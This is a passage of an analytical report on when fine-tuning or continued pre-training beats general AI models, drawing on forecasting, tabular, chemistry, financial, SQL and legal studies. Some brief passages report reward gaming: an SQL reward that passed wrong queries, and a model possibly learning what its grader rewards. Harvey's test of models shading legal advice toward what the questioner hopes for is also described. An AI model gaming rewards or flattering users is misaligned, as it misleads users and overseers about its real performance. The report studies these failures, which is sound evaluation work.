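The model must also be able to learn from the text. Qwen2.5-0.5B had plenty of medicine left to learn, but its score on the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the similarly small Qwen3-0.6B improved a lot.

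The rule is circular if the only evidence of a gap is that training helped. A company needs to measure the gap before training, and it can start by checking whether adding relevant documents to the prompt fixes the base model's errors. If it does, retrieval will usually be cheaper than continued pre-training. Doll and colleagues recommend combining domain training with retrieval where factual precision matters most. Continued pre-training is more likely to justify its cost when the data are not text at all, or when the missing knowledge is spread across a large body of text that general models haven't seen. The private legal material that Thomson Reuters has used may be an example of such text.

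## Tables, time series and scientific data

Much commercial prediction uses numbers instead of prose. Telephone companies predict which customers will leave, banks detect fraudulent payments, and retailers estimate how many umbrellas to order. Text models transfer well partly because words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, whereas a 3 can mean three months of arrears in one table and three children in another. Training on other people's numbers is therefore less obviously useful, and in 2024 it often didn't help.

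### Tuned models trained only on the target data

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compares models pre-trained for genomics, satellite imaging or time series with models trained only on each task's own data, across more than 50 tasks.

DASHA is a procedure that automates the work of a specialist who designs a model for a particular task in genomics or satellite imaging. It starts from ordinary convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a DNA sequence or across an image. One search picks the width of each layer's filters and the spacing between the points they cover, and another picks the training settings. DASHA then trains whichever network did best on validation data.

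For time series they used autoregression, a century-old method that forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last p values:

next value = c + w₁ × (last value) + w₂ × (the one before) + … + w_p × (the value p steps back)

The Auto-AR procedure uses a statistical test to decide whether to forecast the values themselves or the changes between them. It then chooses p, the number of past values each forecast uses, with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra weights. Most automatic forecasting software stops at a p of about five, while Auto-AR could usually go up to 512, and this longer history was critical to its accuracy.

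| Field | Tasks | Measure | Best pre-trained model | Trained on target data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 18 | Average score (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images | 9 | Average score, % (higher is better) | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Time series | 28 | Average error (lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The paper's claim that Auto-AR matches or beats every open pre-trained forecaster is slightly overstated, because four of them had a lower average error. But the largest difference was only 2.4%, and Auto-AR has at most 513 parameters, while the others have a million or more. The satellite comparison may slightly favor DASHA, since Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained models themselves and got lower scores than the models' developers had published.

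The researchers also repeated the comparison with a fifth of the training data. Only one pre-trained model beat the simple models on satellite images, one on time series and two on genomics. But a fifth of a benchmark dataset can still be far more than 50 examples.

### Newer forecasting models

Pre-trained forecasters have improved since then. The best-known families are Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Google released TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model, on 31 August 2026. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), the model was trained on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series. It can forecast a user's series without being trained on it. It cuts the series into blocks of 32 points, treats each block much as a language model treats a word, and produces the whole forecast at once.

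Contamination is a problem for forecasting benchmarks too. According to *TS-ICL* (2026), the reported overlap between one popular benchmark and the training data is 28% for Moirai-2.0, a forecaster from Salesforce, and 10% for TimesFM-2.5. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) avoided this by testing 13 methods on data from 2026. The table shows the lowest average error in each family of methods, relative to the error of a naive forecast on earlier data.

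| Series | Pre-trained | Trained on the dataset | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.227 | 1.045 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

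The pre-trained models performed best on the first five groups. On electricity, the classical Theta method ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the best pre-trained models, and on exchange rates no method was reliably better than any other. The pre-trained models' margin also depends on the method they are compared with. On air quality, the best pre-trained model beat the best classical method by 13% but beat a neural network trained on the dataset by only 1%.

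Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model came out before January 2026, which is wrong for TimesFM-3. However, TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in 2023, and leaving the model out changes the results little. On weekly Wikipedia views, Chronos-2's error was still 26% lower than the best classical method's.

The largest gains were on Wikipedia views, which also make up most of TimesFM's training data. On those series, the TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places above the Chronos models, compared with 0.09 places on other series. The difference is modest and could have a cause other than the training data. Still, a company whose data don't resemble public data has reason to expect a smaller gain than the benchmarks suggest.

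Pre-trained models compare best with classical methods when the history is short. Ebrahim and colleagues used 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and gave each method only the last 24 months. TimesFM-3's average error was 11% below that of automatic ARIMA, a standard classical method, and 5% below that of a combination of three classical methods. With 48 months, TimesFM-3 and the combination were about level, and with the full history, typically 281 months, they had the same error.

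Their simulations, which no model can have memorised, suggest why. Two years of monthly data were too few for automatic ARIMA to estimate a seasonal pattern, so it fitted a model without one. With at least four years, its error on one type of seasonal series was 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's. But repeating the previous year's values also beat TimesFM-3 on those series, at every length tested.

### Forecasts and the user's goal

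A forecast with a lower average error can still suit the user badly. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a product that, like many spare parts, sells in only about 30% of periods. TimesFM-3 had a lower average absolute error than the usual methods for such products, but a forecast of zero sales in every period had an even lower one. When most periods have no sales, the forecast that minimises absolute error is close to zero, and a shop that ordered stock on this basis would keep running out.

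TimesFM-3's output contains the information the shop needs. For each period, the model gives nine points of a probability distribution and uses the middle one as its main forecast. Averaging the nine points instead removed nearly all the bias and matched the best specialised methods, though simple averages of past sales did equally well. This is close to a goal mismatch, since the default forecast is not the quantity the shop needs, but here the user can fix it with one line of code.

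Safety stock also depends on how uncertain a forecast is. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests, ranges that pre-trained models predicted would contain the true value 80% of the time did so only 71% to 75% of the time on average. A company that sets its safety stock from such ranges should first check them against its own past sales.

### How a model predicts a table it has never seen

Gradient-boosted trees are the standard that other methods for tables have to beat. The best-known programs, LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They train a new model from scratch for every table.

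TabPFN, a line of models from the company Prior Labs, learns from invented tables. A program draws random rules that link some columns to others, generates rows that follow the rules, and picks one column as the answer. The model sees some rows with their answers and has to predict the answers for the rest. According to *OmniTabBench* (2026), TabPFN's pre-training covered millions of such tables. Because the rules change from table to table, the model can't rely on memorising them and has to learn how to work out a rule from labelled rows.

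An ideal model trained this way would calculate

P(answer | new row, labelled rows) = Σ P(answer | new row, rule) × P(rule | labelled rows)

where the sum runs over every rule the program could have drawn. With few labelled rows, many rules still fit, and the prediction averages over them. The choice of random rules therefore makes up for some of the missing data.

To use the model, a company supplies its labelled rows and the new rows together, and the model's parameters don't change. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest version, which encodes each cell by its value and by its rank within the column, so a skewed column such as income causes less trouble. The model then condenses each row into a list of numbers, compares the new row with all the labelled ones, and gives each labelled row a weight. The probability of an answer is the total weight of the labelled rows with that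 answer. If past customers who left receive 70% of the weight, the model gives the new customer a 70% chance of leaving.

The model transfers a general skill at finding patterns in tables. It has learned nothing about telephone customers, and it can't make up for a missing column, such as the one recording who paid in the director's loan example. Because the training tables are invented, no benchmark table can leak into pre-training, although developers can still adjust the invented tables after seeing where their model does badly.

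### The margin over gradient-boosted trees

The standard benchmark is TabArena, a set of 51 real tables that its curators selected from 1,053 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The tables have between 748 and 150,000 rows, and the curators tried to exclude leaked answers, wrong labels and duplicates (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026). Prior Labs compared TabPFN-3.5 with gradient-boosted trees that had been tuned and combined across many settings. The win rates in the table below are calculated from the benchmark's Elo ratings. "Room for improvement" is the average percentage by which error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each table.

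| Training rows | Tables | TabPFN-3.5's expected win rate | Room for improvement: TabPFN-3.5 | Room for improvement: best trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 93% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| 500 to 10,000 | 36 | 92% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 15 | 98% | 2.1% | 10.9% |

TabPFN-3.5 wins nearly every time, but by a moderate margin. Judging by the last two columns, its error is roughly a tenth lower than the trees' in both size groups. The transfer law for Python would suggest a larger advantage on smaller tables, but these results don't show one. Prior Labs sells access to its models, and the free licence doesn't allow commercial use.

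TabArena splits each table into training and test rows at random, which can make a task too easy. For example, a model meant to predict equipment failures at a new factory can score well by recognising individual machines if rows from the same machine appear in both the training and test data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables with 100 to a million training rows. Where the task calls for it, the benchmark keeps all rows from one group, such as a hospital, together in either the training or the test data, or tests only on later rows.

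Pre-trained models were clearly best on half of these tables, tied for best on another fifth, and lost on the other 42. After the researchers controlled for other differences between tables, only two properties predicted a worse result: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from new groups. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped build other pre-trained table models, so they had no commercial reason to look for these weaknesses.

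TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later, trained on synthetic tables designed partly to address them. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first overall on BeyondArena and matches the best methods on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows. Part of that gain came from changing the test, which removes the group identifier from many grouped tables. Restoring the identifier moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on the tables in that size range. Prior Labs argues that the change is fair because tuned models already benefit from the groups during validation. Tuned neural networks still lead on larger tables.

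Results on loan data are consistent with the size limit. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), CatBoost beat the earlier TabPFN-3 on only two datasets: one for predicting defaults, with 307,511 rows, and one for predicting the size of losses, with 58,862 rows.

### More pre-training without better results

Labelled molecules are scarce because each label usually takes a laboratory experiment, so chemists have pre-trained models on billions of unlabelled ones. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* tests whether more pre-training helps. The researchers wrote each molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO), hid some symbols and trained models with up to 204 million parameters to fill them in. They then applied the models to 36 prediction tasks.

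Pre-training loss fell with every increase in model size, data or training time. Larger models also tended to do better on the tasks, but more data and longer training helped less consistently. For a model with about 5 million parameters, increasing the pre-training data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually improved results, but increasing it to 5.3 billion brought little gain or made results worse. In a separate test of training time, results peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data, although developers often train for several passes.

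The damage was clearest when the researchers froze the model and trained only a simple final layer. Results tended to get worse on 26 of the 36 tasks as pre-training continued and the loss fell. Two other measures meant to predict transfer also failed. One plausible reason is that a model can keep getting better at the notation without learning more about how a molecule behaves in the body. A company choosing among saved versions of such a model should test them on its own task. The electrocardiogram models give similar grounds for caution, since the larger ones reduced the amount of data needed by less.

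A network's design can also suit one kind of data better than another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models to measure this. They replaced the activation functions, the fixed curves that a network applies to its internal values, with adjustable curves and tuned them on one dataset. They then froze the curves and used them in new models trained from scratch on another dataset, so only 128 numbers carried over.

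The tuned curves nearly always improved results on the dataset they were tuned on. Curves tuned on English also improved results on code and did about as well as the standard curves on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard curves on English and code, and most didn't work well even on other types of mathematics question.

These models had at most 120 million parameters and were trained on text, so the experiment can't show which design is best for tables. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DNA. When they repeated their search 15 times on each of three tasks, the filters it selected were similar within each task but differed between tasks. Many pre-trained scientific models use designs from language or vision with few changes, which may be one reason tuned networks could match them.

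### Where pre-training pays

| Data | Amount | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tables | 500 to 100,000 labelled rows | A pre-trained table model |
| Ordinary tables | More than 100,000 rows | Tuned trees or neural networks |
| Tables where new rows come from new sites or groups | Any | Both, tested on groups kept out of training |
| Seasonal series | Fewer than about four cycles | A pre-trained forecaster, checked against last year's values |
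| Seasonal series | Four cycles or more | A classical combination or a pre-trained forecaster |
| Products that sell only now and then | Any | The average and spread of past sales |
| DNA, satellite images, molecules | Hundreds of examples or more | A tuned network, with a pre-trained model as a rival |

The evidence for the last row is older than for the others, and newer pre-trained models may now outperform tuned networks there. For forecasting, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recommends trying a pre-trained model before building one, then testing it on recent private data. Trying one takes little effort because it needs no training.

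The table includes little evidence about the smallest datasets. TabArena's smallest training sets have about 500 rows, and BeyondArena excludes datasets with fewer than 100. A pre-trained table model might have its greatest advantage with 50 rows, but these benchmarks don't test datasets that small.

When a model performs poorly for lack of data, its inputs can also be partly at fault. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) tests LightGBM on products left out of its training data. The model's scaled error rose by as much as 0.311, and on some data it forecast only two thirds of actual sales. Without the product label, LightGBM had to rely on features that products share, and its error rose by at most 0.061. A model designed to carry each product's state forward under planned prices and promotions did better still on most datasets.

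## Company reports on private knowledge and expert judgment

The knowledge a company most wants a model to learn is often private or something its experts have never written down, so most of the evidence about it comes from the companies themselves. Bridgewater, C3 AI and Thomson Reuters published detailed accounts in 2026.

### What an investor wants to read

Investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater receive more articles, research and email than they can read, and the fund wanted a model to pick out what matters. It trained one using Tinker, a service sold by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes six tasks:

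- judging whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- judging whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates
- judging whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- judging whether a research document contains any one-off analysis or only recurring boilerplate, and finding the last page of that analysis
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
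- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email

Accuracy was the share of documents on which a model agreed with Bridgewater's investors. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% with a prompt that only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reworded some of the questions. For example, the models did better on articles when they could choose between "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". The middle option suits news such as a small company's stock market listing, which is clearly financial but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Changes like this raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation didn't raise it any more. The best frontier model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors expect from a system they could trust.

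The fine-tuned model, based on the open-weight Qwen3-235B, was correct on 84.7% of documents. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 21.8% for the best frontier model, which is the basis for the companies' claim of 29.8% fewer mistakes. The fine-tuned model also cost 13.8 times less to run per task, not counting the cost of training it or paying experts to label documents.

The first labels came from contractors without investment expertise, and models trained on them did poorly. When the team read a model's reasoning, they found that many of the labels were wrong. To save the investors' time, they trained a model on the contractors' labels, had it relabel the same documents, and sent the investors only those where its label differed from the contractors'. A model usually reproduces the answers it was trained on, so a disagreement suggests a hard case or a wrong label. This should catch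 isolated mistakes. But if the contractors had marked every stock market listing as interesting, the model would probably have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those cases.

### The training recipe

Bridgewater started with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the one-example experiments, and then made three changes. Each training batch covered a single task, with the six tasks taking turns. A different loss function, CISPO, limited how much any one token could influence an update, with separate limits for increases and decreases. The third change, on-policy distillation, kept the model close to a "teacher", which was an earlier copy of itself:

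adjusted reward = reward − β × average(log p_model − log p_teacher)

The average covers the tokens in one attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An attempt loses some of its reward if the model assigns it a much higher probability than the teacher does. Every 20 steps, the current model replaced the teacher if its validation score was the best so far.

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Average accuracy (%) |
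|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5 |
| Full recipe | 84.7 |
| Full recipe without single-task batches | 72.2 |
| Full recipe without the new loss function | 74.6 |
| Full recipe without distillation | 72.4 |
| Full recipe with the original model as a fixed teacher | 81.6 |

Removing one change at a time lowered accuracy by 12.5, 10.1 and 12.3 points. These losses add up to about 35 points, yet the full recipe beat plain GRPO by only 11. With either single-task batches or distillation removed, the model did slightly worse than with plain GRPO. Either the changes work well only in combination, or results vary a lot from one training run to the next. Repeated runs would show which, but Thinking Machines reports only one score for each version.

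The choice of recipe therefore changed the score by more than the final 6.5-point lead. A company using the same labels with a standard recipe would have ended up almost five points behind the best prompted frontier model.

### How much can experts put into words?

Bridgewater argues that a prompt can convey only the intuition an expert can put into words, while training on examples lets a model learn the rest. In its version of the study, which has the same title, Bridgewater attributes the result to its investors' labels rather than to public financial text. For example, investors marked an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant, though both concern geopolitics and finance. If other readers would label the same articles differently, the λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is large, and more public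 text wouldn't solve the problem.

The scores only partly support this argument. Better prompts cut the error rate from about 50% to about 25%, so the experts could put a good deal of their knowledge into words. Three of the six tasks involve finding boilerplate, which probably depends more on Bridgewater's conventions than on market judgment. From plain GRPO to the full recipe, average accuracy across all six tasks rose 11 points, while average F1 on the three relevance tasks rose only 4, from 89% to 93%. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the gap suggests that much of the late improvement came from the boilerplate tasks.

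The frontier models were also at a disadvantage because Bridgewater gave them prompts but didn't fine-tune them. Bridgewater reports no test with similar labelled documents in their prompts, although that method helped GPT-4 on medical questions. It also doesn't report how Qwen3-235B, before fine-tuning, did with the experts' best prompts, which would separate the effect of training from the effect of better instructions.

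The text gives no error bars or test-set sizes. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 6.5-point lead would be about 7.6 points with 200 test documents, so the lead could be luck. With 1,000 documents, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Bridgewater also chose the tasks, using only data it could release. It reports similar results on many other internal tasks but doesn't publish them. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* adds that both companies have an interest in selling their products.

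### Wrong labels in a public skill

Expert checking can also help with skills that are common in general models' training data, such as writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn ordinary questions into SQL, using data from BIRD, a public benchmark. Their paper, *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*, is a second study with Bridgewater and Thinking Machines.

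Experts checked 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found errors in 61% of them, according to the same team's technical paper, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In 52%, the query given as correct was wrong. Training Qwen3-235B on the corrected examples instead of BIRD's original training set raised its accuracy by 11 to 16 points on four tests. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives a range of 8.2 to 13.9 points, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, and also attributes a substantial share of the improvement to data quality.

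AI review was a poor substitute for the experts. OpenAI's o3 was right about 90.6% of the errors it flagged, but it caught only 24.5% of those the experts found. Bridgewater's document study used a different method to detect wrong labels, but it could also have missed many.

The standard reward was also flawed because it gave full marks to any query that returned the right result on one particular database. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of order totals, and passed because every order in that database contained a single item. A program that tests whether two queries always give the same result found that 32.8% of the rewarded queries weren't equivalent to the correct one.

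In 24.2% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the model ignored information it had been given. In one example, the prompt defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model looked for foods with less than 5 milligrams, the usual American labelling rule. This resembles the mowing invoice, where the model had the customer's manual and still chose the common account. The standard reward did not penalise this error when both definitions returned the same rows.

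The researchers therefore reduced the reward for queries that weren't equivalent. They also required the model to turn each supplied fact into a condition and check its query against those conditions. Accuracy for another open-weight model, Kimi-K2.6, rose from 88.6% with clean data alone to 91.4% with both changes. The errors followed what the model had learned in pre-training, which makes a goal mismatch plausible. But the 2.8-point gain reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much came from using the supplied facts.

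The model scored 92.97% by voting among 16 answers, against a published human score of 92.96%. The test has about 500 questions, so this is a tie. The human score also comes from a different set of BIRD questions. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s at roughly seven to eight times the cost, but neither had trained on the corrected examples, which also teach BIRD's conventions for handling ties and duplicates, among other things.

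### C3 AI's private programming language

C3 AI sells software for building business applications. Developers write these applications using the company's private Type System, and public training data contain almost nothing about it. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 97 of the company's own programming tasks. For each task, the model completed an empty function from a description, and automated tests checked the code.

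| Set-up | Tasks passed | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Frontier models as agents with tools | 60% to 61% | About 2 minutes |
| C3 AI's fine-tuned model, Narwhal | 74% | Under 1 second |

The documentation search brought no measurable improvement. Delgoshaie and colleagues conclude that the models found relevant text but weren't fluent enough in the system to use it. The agents' results suggest this is only part of the explanation. Without any training, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than five times as many tasks when they had tools and guidance for working with the platform. One search may have missed much of what a task required.

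Narwhal leads the agents by about 13 tasks, roughly the margin of error for a test this small. Its speed advantage is much clearer. Two minutes is too long for a programmer waiting for a line of code, but it may be fine for work that runs overnight.

C3 AI made Narwhal, a 27-billion-parameter model, by continuing an open-weight model's pre-training on the company's code and then using reinforcement learning. Over five generations, a stronger base model always produced a stronger specialist, but continued pre-training alone levelled off at a score of about 75% on the company's work. This resembles the transfer gap in Barnett's formula, because a better general model didn't remove the need to learn the private system.

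For the reinforcement learning, the company collected questions that Narwhal had answered badly in real use, and another model scored its new answers against a list of criteria. The score on held-out questions rose from 65% to 83%. Some of that gain may come from Narwhal learning what the scoring model rewards. But its pass rate also rose by 6 to 8 points on the programming tasks, which weren't part of this training and were graded by automated tests. This is good evidence that Narwhal learned something real about the system.

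The figures don't quite fit together, because a model that reached 75% after continued pre-training and gained 6 to 8 points from reinforcement learning should have scored more than 74%. They may come from different tests or versions, but the company doesn't explain. It also gives no score for the untrained base model on the 97 tasks, and no result for Narwhal with the agents' tools. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the result comes from training rather than the base model, or whether training and tools work better together.

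### Thomson Reuters and its archive

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency. In August 2026 it launched its own model, Thomson, based on the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. In the technical report, *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how the company and its partners selected 200 billion tokens for continued pre-training from more than 19 trillion tokens of public and private text. The mixture was roughly equal parts company documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents, and general data to preserve the model's other abilities. One rewrite turned a dense court opinion into a lesson with questions and answers.

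The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole effort, which included staff, experts, partners and earlier experiments. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company also had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and decades of curated data, which others can't easily copy.

*Training hard, then merging*

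Chen and colleagues tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. These gentler methods preserved more general ability but taught the model less about law. After later training on preferences and rewards, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pre-training. Training aggressively and then merging the result with the earlier model, as Doll and colleagues did for German medicine, worked better. With the same later training, the merged model beat the one without continued pre-training on both legal and general tests. This comparison is a useful control, although it tests the whole training mixture rather than the private documents alone.

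The finished model averaged 78.5% across 24 test categories, compared with 73.0% for its base model. More than half of that gain came from two categories, political neutrality and handling long documents. The long-document gain was already present after an early stage that adjusted the model's values, before training on the 200 billion tokens. The average across the ten legal categories rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, with the largest gain on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. Coding fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, and general factual accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.7%.

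*Comparisons with unequal tools*

The company also had 35 attorney editors compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. On 2,009 legal tasks, they preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons with each of five frontier models, and the other model in 26% to 33%. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases and news, while the other models searched the web. The editors preferred Thomson mainly for completeness and usefulness. They rated its legal soundness about the same as the others', between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher.

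In tests that removed parts of the system, the full version beat one with only news search by 57% to 24% on legal questions, but roughly tied with the model on its own, 41% to 40%. It is therefore unclear how much the legal tools contributed to the win over other companies' models.

The same problem affects the result the company values most. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that 83% of Thomson's claims were supported by the sources they cited, compared with 65% and 68% for two frontier models. Thomson used Westlaw and the company's legal guides, while the other models used the open web. Access to checked sources may explain much of the difference.

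Thomson Reuters also claims more in its marketing than the technical evidence supports. A product page ranks the Thomson model first on PRBench Legal Hard, a difficult legal benchmark, with a score of 0.352. In the technical report, the model scores 31.6%, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.8 at 31.5%.

*Experts who disagree*

Much of what the company wanted to teach the model was never in its archive. Kardos-Nyheim says the editors' published articles omit the arguments they rejected and their reasons for narrowing a claim. Lawyers also had to teach the model which legal issues matter commercially. For example, a promise to cover another party's losses is important in most contracts but rarely in a confidentiality agreement.

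Experts often disagree on such judgments. In one study he cites, three legal experts scored the same answers, and their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all their judgments could learn a compromise that none of them would accept. Bridgewater doesn't report how often its investors agree with one another, so it is hard to tell how close 84.7% is to the best possible score.

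*Where the company uses its model*

When Thomson Reuters launched its own language model, Thomson, it made the model the default for reviewing large batches of documents in its legal assistant, CoCounsel, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson its own proprietary LLM trained on Westlaw* (2026). Customers can switch to another model. In October, chief technology officer Joel Hron told Lorica that Thomson handled about 5% to 10% of CoCounsel's inference, the work of running models. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones handled the rest.

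Hron expects Thomson's share to grow, and the model was only two months old. Even so, the company has a financial reason to use its own cheaper model wherever it is good enough, so the low share suggests that a specialised model can be worth having for one high-volume job without replacing general models elsewhere.

### The failures nobody publishes

These reports show that adaptation can work for companies with unusual data, experts and engineers, but not how often it works. Suppose 100 companies each fine-tune a model that ends up no better than a general one, with both models right about 80% of the time. If each company compares the two on 100 documents, about 12 would see their own model ahead by 6.5 points or more by luck. If only those 12 wrote about it, every published report would describe a success.

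Chance can bias results, and so can a company that chooses its best task, compares its model with a weak prompt, or stops at the recipe that gives the best score. Outsiders can't repeat the test when the data are private, as they are at C3 AI. The results also become outdated quickly, as BloombergGPT's did.

In a broader survey, *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Unlike the companies in the success stories, fourteen of these teams used models without any fine-tuning. Two of the teams said that general models already met their needs. Others objected to the work of fine-tuning and to repeating it whenever the base model changed. Three of the four teams with strict time limits had adapted a model, so speed was one reason to do so, as it was at C3 AI.

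This sample is also biased. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks and studied only systems that had reached users or a trial, so abandoned projects are missing here too. The evidence is less independent than the number of reports suggests, because Daniel Kang co-wrote this survey and both Bridgewater studies.

Thomson Reuters described its failed attempts with gentler training after a later attempt succeeded. A company whose last attempt failed has little reason to publish and may not have a result to report. Fifteen of the 20 teams in the survey had no fixed set of test cases, so they would have had trouble measuring whether fine-tuning helped.

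## Legal work: general and adapted models compared over time

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, reported in *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings* (Harvey, 2025) that by May 2025 seven general models had overtaken the system it had built for legal work. Less than a year earlier, it had announced that its own models beat the leading general ones. Harvey and its partners have since published results for several more generations of models, so law is a good field for studying how long an adapted model's lead lasts.

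### Harvey's first lead

Both reports used BigLaw Bench, a set of tasks that Harvey's lawyers based on the work law firms bill for, such as listing the contradictions in five trial exhibits. A response earns points for each requirement it meets and loses points for faults such as invented sources. The score is the net points as a percentage of those available, so a response that earns 80 out of 100 points and loses 6 gets 74%. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reports that Harvey's own models scored 74% in August 2024.

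The announcement doesn't explain how Harvey made those models, so their lead may have come from prompts and document search as well as from training. The seven general models that later scored higher also benefited from being set up within Harvey's own product. The 2025 result therefore shows that Harvey could do better by putting a newer general model into its system, but not that a law firm would have done as well using the general model directly.

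General models later passed 74% without that help. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that their scores rose from about 60% for GPT-4o and its contemporaries to about 90% for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Harvey contributed to this rise. Its co-founder Pereyra says in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that the company shares data with the big developers to help improve their models. He also says further training was previously not worthwhile for Harvey because the next pre-trained model soon absorbed the gains.

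General models have become better at classifying hearsay. US evidence law distinguishes statements that are not hearsay from statements that are hearsay but still admissible, and early models often mixed up the two groups or reversed them. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at drafting but still struggled with hearsay. By February 2026, most models could classify the statements correctly, especially if they could search the web.

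Harvey also used the benchmark to check for one mismatch between training goals and users' goals, the tendency to give answers the user would like. Some investors in a fund have a clause that entitles them to any better terms the fund gives to others. Harvey asked models whether certain actions would trigger such a clause, first neutrally, then as a fund manager hoping for a loophole, and then as an investor hoping to benefit. The facts were the same each time, so a model whose prediction moved towards the questioner's interest showed this tendency. Harvey identified models prone to it but published no figures.

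### The all-pass rule

With scores at 90%, BigLaw Bench left little room to tell strong models apart. In May 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, which has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. In each task, an agent receives a folder of documents and a short instruction like those partners give to junior lawyers.

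One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team. The folder contains eight important contracts among other papers. The 57 grading criteria cover nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. One criterion requires the memo to report that a licence would stop being exclusive after the sale, and another requires it to calculate the total financial exposure.

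The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, since a missed risk could change the economics of the deal.

Under this rule, small differences in reliability produce large differences in pass rates. Tasks have about 60 criteria on average. A model with a 98% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass 30% of 60-criterion tasks (0.98⁶⁰). At 99%, it would pass 55%. Real failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, so actual pass rates are higher than this formula predicts. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of criteria and passes 27% of tasks, while the formula predicts about 10%.

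The same arithmetic applies to the grader, which is also a language model. If it wrongly failed 1% of criteria, even a flawless memo would fail 45% of the time. A faulty criterion is worse because it can make a task impossible to pass. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no model could satisfy from its private test set of 120 tasks, so up to 17 of those tasks, or 14%, may have been impossible to pass before then.

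### A tie on quality, at a fraction of the price

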